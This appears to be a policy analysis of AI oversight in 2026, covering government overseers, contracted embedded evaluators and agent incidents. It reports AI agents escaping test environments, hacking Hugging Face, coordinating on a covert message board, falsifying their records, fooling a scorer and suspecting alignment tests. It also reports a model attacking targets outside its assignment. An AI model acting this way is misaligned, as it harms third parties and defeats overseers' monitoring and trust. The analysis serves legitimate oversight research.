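The hardest objection to a single government overseer is that it could trade leniency for favours or use what it learns for its own ends. The US government is both a supervisor and a customer of AI companies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. An official who found a serious fault in one of those systems would have to choose between warning the public and protecting a programme the military relies on.

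The government can also punish a company that refuses to cooperate. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a supply chain blacklist in response, LBC reports. The June export letter followed within months, but its stated reason was security and relations had been improving, so the timing does not show that the letter was retaliation. The public could not check whether it was, because only the government and the company had the evidence.

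Information about hacking abilities is especially easy to misuse. The NSA spies as well as protects, so it can report a flaw that a model finds or keep it for an attack. The clearinghouse in the June order favours patching, but outsiders will not know whether the agency follows that preference.

Federal testers also show signs of losing some of their independence. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had asked staff at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Neither the critics nor the former officials pointed to a finding that anyone had changed.

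Supporters of a single government overseer usually reply that a government, unlike a company, answers to courts, a legislature and voters. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that under a bill Anthropic drafted, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only federal judges in Washington could order it. The risk would have to be imminent and about as large as a "catastrophic risk" under California's law. The bill would keep a single overseer but make it harder for the department to threaten a company into granting favours. It would do less to prevent leniency, because a judge cannot act on a danger that the department decides not to report. Under the June 2026 export letter, by contrast, the department acted without a judge's approval.

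Congress and voters have some influence as well. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, but CAISI had not resumed by November. Democrats then won large majorities in the midterm elections. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing, and he sees signs that a law requiring incident reports to Congress could win support from both parties. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House. Democrats have about 250 seats, so they would need dozens of Republicans.

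These checks work only if judges, legislators and voters know what the overseer knows. The public learned about the September request because sources spoke to Politico, and the reported reversal came 17 days later, though nobody has shown that the publicity caused it. Mandatory reports to Congress would make these checks less dependent on leaks, but they would also make Congress a second overseer. A defender of the host government can accept that and still argue for excluding auditors, foreign governments and the public. The argument then supports informing one country's institutions rather than one agency, and other countries would still depend on what the US government chose to tell them.

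## Reviewers admitted by contract and what they may see and publish

Under the third approach, a developer gives outsiders access without a government requiring it. The company chooses expert reviewers, signs a contract with each and shows them material that it would not publish. The reviewers with the widest access are embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both moved towards this approach in autumn 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected.

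### Why a developer would choose its own reviewers

Some safety claims are hard to prove in public. A developer might say that nothing in a model's training rewarded it for cheating, but proving this would mean revealing training data and methods that would also help a rival build a stronger model. Apollo Research argues that an independent reviewer could examine the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. Apollo also thinks that detecting scheming takes skills that developers don't need for building products, so one outside organisation could develop them and use them at several companies. It concedes that this works only if outside reviews become normal practice and do not depend on a single cooperative developer.

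Reviewers can also learn things from private records that a test score would hide. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might lead the company to block its release or remove some of its skills. The model answered correctly, but Apollo could also read its reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate reasoning. In 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison cases. A model that recognises a test may behave better, so the correct answers are weaker evidence that it would not underperform on purpose. Apollo Research (2026) cites this problem as a reason to let evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

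Contracts are also quicker than legislation. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic by October 15, 33 days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators. Illinois's mandatory audits don't begin until 2028.

A reviewer chosen by the developer can still reach unfavorable conclusions. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The nonprofit METR drew on non-public material for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic later gave METR more access.

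Supporters differ on how far to rely on such reviews. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but cannot replace them. Anthropic goes further and compares the reviews to bank supervision, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

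### The September pledges and the White House accord

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, who he said should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to follow Anthropic and promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

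On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called the one-page accord morally binding, but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The accord also does not specify how the reviews should work.

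A company could therefore satisfy the accord with a contract far narrower than the one Altman had promised. In November, OpenAI announced its agreements with evaluators and linked them to the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that the announcement left out Altman's pledge and read the omission as a retreat from that pledge.

### The fight over editorial control

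Anthropic and OpenAI were promising independence in public. But in private talks as late as October 5, they wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks. By October 8 Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not apply to all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want the right to approve the full text, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

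The right to redact can give a company considerable control if it also defines what is confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. The two overlapped in November, when METR published a separate analysis begun before the embedded scheme. It found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the report, including what was driving the speedup. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. The report gave the public an important conclusion it would not otherwise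 have had, but the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in September, in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. In October METR proposed more specific terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

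Fear of losing access can affect a reviewer's report even if the developer makes no threats. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also acknowledged worrying about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and said this worry had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

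### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three-tier system Anthropic adopted for outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact passages and the evaluators may publicly challenge the redactions. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

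METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR says about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can only require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far without revealing what it covers. These publication terms come close to what Amodei promised.

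SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's rights afterwards. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Faculty's work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. When the partnership was announced in September, Anthropic had not yet worked out what Faculty could see or how it would report.

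Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, while METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own money, according to CNBC (2026). Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, worries that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff". He wants governments to license independent verification organisations. In September, California's governor signed one bill that sets up a framework for such organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI, which write contracts with outside reviewers, supported both bills.

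### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already tried a form of embedded evaluation. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and they found several. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

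The four agreements that OpenAI announced on November 16 give assessors some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed of the four. Six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. They will test four claims in turn:

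1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

The third claim takes an outside reviewer into internal deployment, the stage that the law reaches least.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits, and it has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development. Goodfire, which builds tools for interpreting what happens inside a model, will help to monitor and debug training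 runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine also reports that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these points come from the companies' own announcements.

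| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Access | Payer | Redaction and publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | No end date announced | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, privileged material or model architecture | METR, as planned | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly; no veto | Reuters; CNBC |
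| Anthropic and SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | One review | First tier | Not disclosed | Anthropic must approve publication | Reuters |
| Anthropic and Faculty (Accenture) | Model evaluations, adversarial tests, intended behaviour | Not announced | More limited than METR's | Anthropic | More limited rights than METR's | Reuters; CNBC |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records; approved staff | Not disclosed | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz; Mother Jones |
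| OpenAI and METR | Misalignment in one large training run; monitoring later | Not announced | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | Not disclosed | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Mowshowitz; Boise State Public Radio |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not disclosed | Findings go mainly to OpenAI staff; Goodfire also publishes some | Mowshowitz; Mother Jones |
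| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's late-stage alignment tests | Not announced | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | Not disclosed | Transluce publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information | ITPro; Mother Jones; Boise State Public Radio |

All seven arrangements mainly concern misalignment, misuse or the safeguards against them. METR could perhaps raise the conduct of Anthropic's leaders as a matter of company practices, but no reviewer has been publicly assigned to find out who inside a developer commands its models and for what purpose. If insiders tried to seize power, the people who invited the reviewer in could be among the suspects.

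### What employees may tell reviewers

Reviewers learn from documents and test results only what they think to ask about. Employees can point out what a reviewer has missed, so the rules for talking to employees matter a great deal.

OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. If any other employee approaches Apollo, the team must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

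Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo looks for logs that show the gap. If it finds them, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If the logs are missing, or OpenAI withholds them for security reasons, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to make the statement and how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

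The rule reasonably gives the company a chance to correct casual remarks that may be wrong, and it protects Apollo from publishing gossip. But it works worst when the company's managers have something to hide, because they control both the attestation and many of the records that could replace it. An employee is also unlikely to report a problem quietly if the reviewer must first involve the company.

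Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, shortly before it signed these agreements, may make staff more cautious still. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang went public on October 8, a week after losing their jobs. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends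 firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI implied in his exit call that he had leaked intellectual property to outside safety organisations, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had received access to the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the violations were repeated and went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes at length a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders cited "a significant breach of trust"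 beyond what the three had described and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to drop METR, but OpenAI kept METR as one of the four assessors in November. Korbak nevertheless called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back.

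The dismissals could discourage staff from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. Balesni said that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the clarity of those rules "a key early test". Apollo's terms partly clarify this for one project, and they are restrictive.

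### Keeping secrets from travelling between companies

Developers have particular reason to worry about expert reviewers, who may later work with a rival. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally pass on what they have learned. The paper rates leaks by evaluators as unlikely and suggests precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what a reviewer's role requires, logs of every file opened, and secure rooms for reading documents.

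Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic keeps the work of METR's embedded team hidden from other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. It also withholds model architecture from the team because evaluators may work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Information can also be stolen from evaluators. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, which is much less serious than losing a developer's secrets.

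These precautions have drawbacks. Having an employee sit in on interviews defeats the purpose of the private conversations METR asked for. Separating teams weakens Apollo's argument that one organisation can spread its expertise across the industry. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and six of them are already at Anthropic. If each developer insists on its own closed team, a shortage of qualified people may limit outside review before a lack of money does.

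Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some test questions hidden from developers, since a test loses much of its value once a model's makers have seen it. This will be difficult for a reviewer who works on the developer's devices while one of its employees watches.

### Two scales for the depth of access

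Terms like "deep access" and "employee-like" are hard to compare across companies. Charnock and Tlaie propose three access levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, based on how far a reviewer can probe the model, how much information the developer supplies and how much time the reviewer is given.

At AL1, the evaluator can only question the model and read its answers, and receives minimal background information. At AL2, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal signals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and receives substantial information. AL3 gives the evaluator full access to the model's internals, including the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information. The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three phrases in the Code, from "best practice"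 for AL1 to "more innovative" processes for AL3, but this is their own interpretation, not the Commission's.

The new arrangements fit these levels unevenly. METR probably has close to AL3 information at Anthropic, except on model architecture, but it is less clear what it can do with the model's internals. Apollo's checkpoints, training data and four months at OpenAI suggest at least AL2 on information and time. By contrast, Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. At OpenAI, METR can sample checkpoints, which alone would be AL1, but it also sees training and monitoring records well beyond that level. Goodfire may have the deepest technical access of the four because it analyses models' internals, although its findings go mainly to OpenAI. SecureBio is reviewing a document, a kind of access the scale was not designed to describe.

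AVERI's AI Assurance Levels instead measure how much confidence an audit can justify. The four levels range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and METR, which cover chosen questions or a single training run, fit best near the bottom. METR's work at Anthropic covers more and may rank higher, depending on how many of the company's records METR can check itself. None of the seven arrangements comes near the top level, because an auditor guarding against deception could not let the developer choose the witnesses, as OpenAI does with Apollo, or decide which records to withhold.

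## What outside oversight has caught and missed in recent incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI signed most of their agreements with reviewers after a summer in which AI models under test broke into other organisations' systems. It is too early to judge those agreements by their results, so the incidents are better evidence of what outsiders add. The attack on Hugging Face has the fullest public record.

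### Ten weeks from the first warning to the culprit

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report that traces the attack back to May. During a training run on May 12, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note for other agents in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By May 26 some agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and going online without permission.

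Security staff encountered the agents twice more before the attack. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the store to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after heavy agent traffic crashed the store, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet see why the messages between agents mattered.

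The agents set up a new message board on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company had removed the attacker and informed law enforcement. The company knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose model it was.

The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to an outside account where the agents kept stolen credentials. They called Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the same account in its own investigation. A Wall Street Journal report put the gap between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation at roughly ten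 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Staff had the relevant facts by early July, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests put them together.

### Who noticed the other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 set off what ITPro calls a wave of admissions. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by three of its models during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A week later, Meta said that one of its models had gone online on its own and hacked another company, according to SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

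In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, as Aydogan reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). The department had processed none of them, and an official said the model had not compromised the department's systems. California claims that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

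An outsider spotted at least one problem. In October the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed-off environment. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) mentions the case.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Who learned of it, and when | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
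| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face noticed the break-in; OpenAI staff had seen earlier warning signs | Law enforcement and the public by July 16; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on July 20 | About nine days from the start of the break-in to the link | OpenAI; Hugging Face |
| OpenAI models reach non-public data on Australian government websites, June | Not stated | The public, after the Hugging Face disclosure | Not stated | IBTimes UK; ITPro |
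| Anthropic models breach three organisations during misconfigured tests, from April | Not stated; Anthropic disclosed it | The public, July 30 | Up to about three months | Anadolu Agency |
| Anthropic model files visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | Not stated; Anthropic reported it | State Department, October 8; the public, October 9 | About five months for the first, about two for the rest | Aydogan |
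| Meta model hacks another company | Not stated; Meta disclosed it | The public, August 6 | Not stated | SHOOTonline |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tries to send a file to Beijing from a sandbox | Cohere, an outside company | The public, October | Not stated | The Vanguard USA |

According to these accounts, no government agency, auditor or embedded evaluator was the first to notice an incident. This is limited evidence against overseers, because problems they catch early may never become public incidents. The list also depends heavily on what developers chose to admit.

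ITPro traced misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular confirmed that one incident had involved several of its customers. It said it had no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems, and called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during tests.

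### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

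1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The agreement left out three subjects that METR had earlier suggested for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal inquiry. The reviewers could therefore describe the agents' conduct in detail, but they could not assess why OpenAI had restarted the tests on July 7.

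The plan was for two days on site. On the first visit, which ended on July 31, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected and 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. When the reviewers asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the last day. The reviewers wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

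OpenAI invited the reviewers back for August 5 and 6. Before the visit, the reviewers had proposed using a broader set of records, but OpenAI chose to continue with the existing ones, saying the full set would take much longer to reconstruct. While on site, the reviewers picked messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. The results suggested that their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30%.

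The reviewers visited a third time on August 15 and 16. This time OpenAI used a simple search to find agents that had used the message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The reviewers tried to trace another 100 random messages, and found the exact action behind 93 of them and linked six more to agents in their records. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. By the end they had spent six days on site and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

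After the second visit, the reviewers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. The third set of records let them reconstruct the large joint projects on the board, and they discovered that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. If the inquiry had stopped after two days, the reviewers would have given the public a report without being able to say how much of the attack their evidence covered.

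According to the final report, about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the agents' goal as stealing test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to find out how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. Many agents recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them. The reviewers found no case of an agent trying to alert a human.

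OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the engagement. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the reviewers paraphrased others. It also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues stand by their substantive claims, but they also weighed the risk of deterring future invitations, so readers cannot tell which passages that concern affected.

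A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, and suggested that the law should require it for serious incidents. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI shared a great deal for a voluntary review, but the reviewers needed its agreement for every new set of records.

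The reviewers also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the analysis, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), and people could not have read them all in the time available. The reviewers caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied. A second team using the same model could have made the same mistakes, so adding one would have helped less than it seems.

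### What government testers have found

Government testers have contributed most on misuse. UK AISI and CAISI found ways past Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, and the companies strengthened the filters. These are the clearest cases of outsiders finding a weakness and developers fixing it.

UK AISI also gathered evidence on misalignment by testing GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. The test was a simulation with OpenAI's hacking filters turned off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

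These figures show that a government tester can measure a model's tendency to go beyond its task without anyone getting hurt. They do not predict how often customers would see such behaviour, because the released model has filters. The institute reported the results on September 28, after OpenAI had begun releasing the model, so the public could not use them to question the decision to release it.

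### Would testing the finished model have been enough?

The Hugging Face attack is a test of Apollo Research's case for examining training. Soon after the attack, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, made a related point in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

The attack supports him on the timing. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test just before release would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the other 5%, had been through an outside evaluation. That evaluation is dated June 26 on METR's list of public reports, the day agents in one of OpenAI's own tests first took administrator control of the software store.

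A reviewer with access to training records might have seen warning signs weeks before the attack. In a separate account, OpenAI says that agents found ways to communicate and reach the internet during training runs in May and June, although it had not enabled either capability in many of those environments. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained during that period.

But OpenAI staff noticed some of this behaviour in May and the training continued. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting a problem in one record is different from raising an alarm across millions of them. An outside reviewer would have faced the same volume of records with less knowledge of how the systems worked.

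A test of a finished model could have caught the failure, since the agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test that brought out the behaviour. Nobody was watching closely enough to stop it. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. UK AISI's results on Astra also suggest that testers can provoke similar conduct in a simulation.

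Even so, an outside evaluator would have struggled to reproduce the conditions in July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing power to run for days. An estimated 30–40% of the test's target programs could not be broken into by the permitted route, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. A smaller test with solvable tasks might have found nothing. Apollo's case for examining training is therefore sound, but closer monitoring of internal tests would probably have stopped this attack sooner.

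### California's investigation and lawsuit

In August, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, 15 states demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). California opened a formal investigation in September. Around the start of October, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, which he announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

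Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

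The investigation produced a figure that the METR and Redwood report did not cover. OpenAI told Bonta's office that agents under test had escaped its control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta says the company has not answered detailed questions about these episodes. According to a CyberScoop report cited by The Vanguard USA, the complaint describes OpenAI's response to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

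In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson disputes that the company is secretive, citing its technical report, the independent report and its talks with Bonta's office. The spokesperson also says the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

If the state's account is accurate, OpenAI's invited reviewers learned far more in three weeks than an official with legal powers learned in two months. But Bonta can ask questions that the reviewers had agreed not to pursue. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Court proceedings could force the company to produce internal messages about the decisions of June 27 and July 7, but this would happen long after the attack.

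### Where a second informed overseer could have saved time

Of these incidents, the Hugging Face case is the one in which outside oversight seems most likely to have helped. OpenAI could have been required to report the July 5 compromise of its software store to a government body that also received Hugging Face's report. That body would then have known by July 16 that one company's agents had recently broken out of a hacking test and that another company was looking for the owner of an AI attacker. It could have asked OpenAI to compare records that day, four days before the companies made the connection themselves. That might have prevented the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

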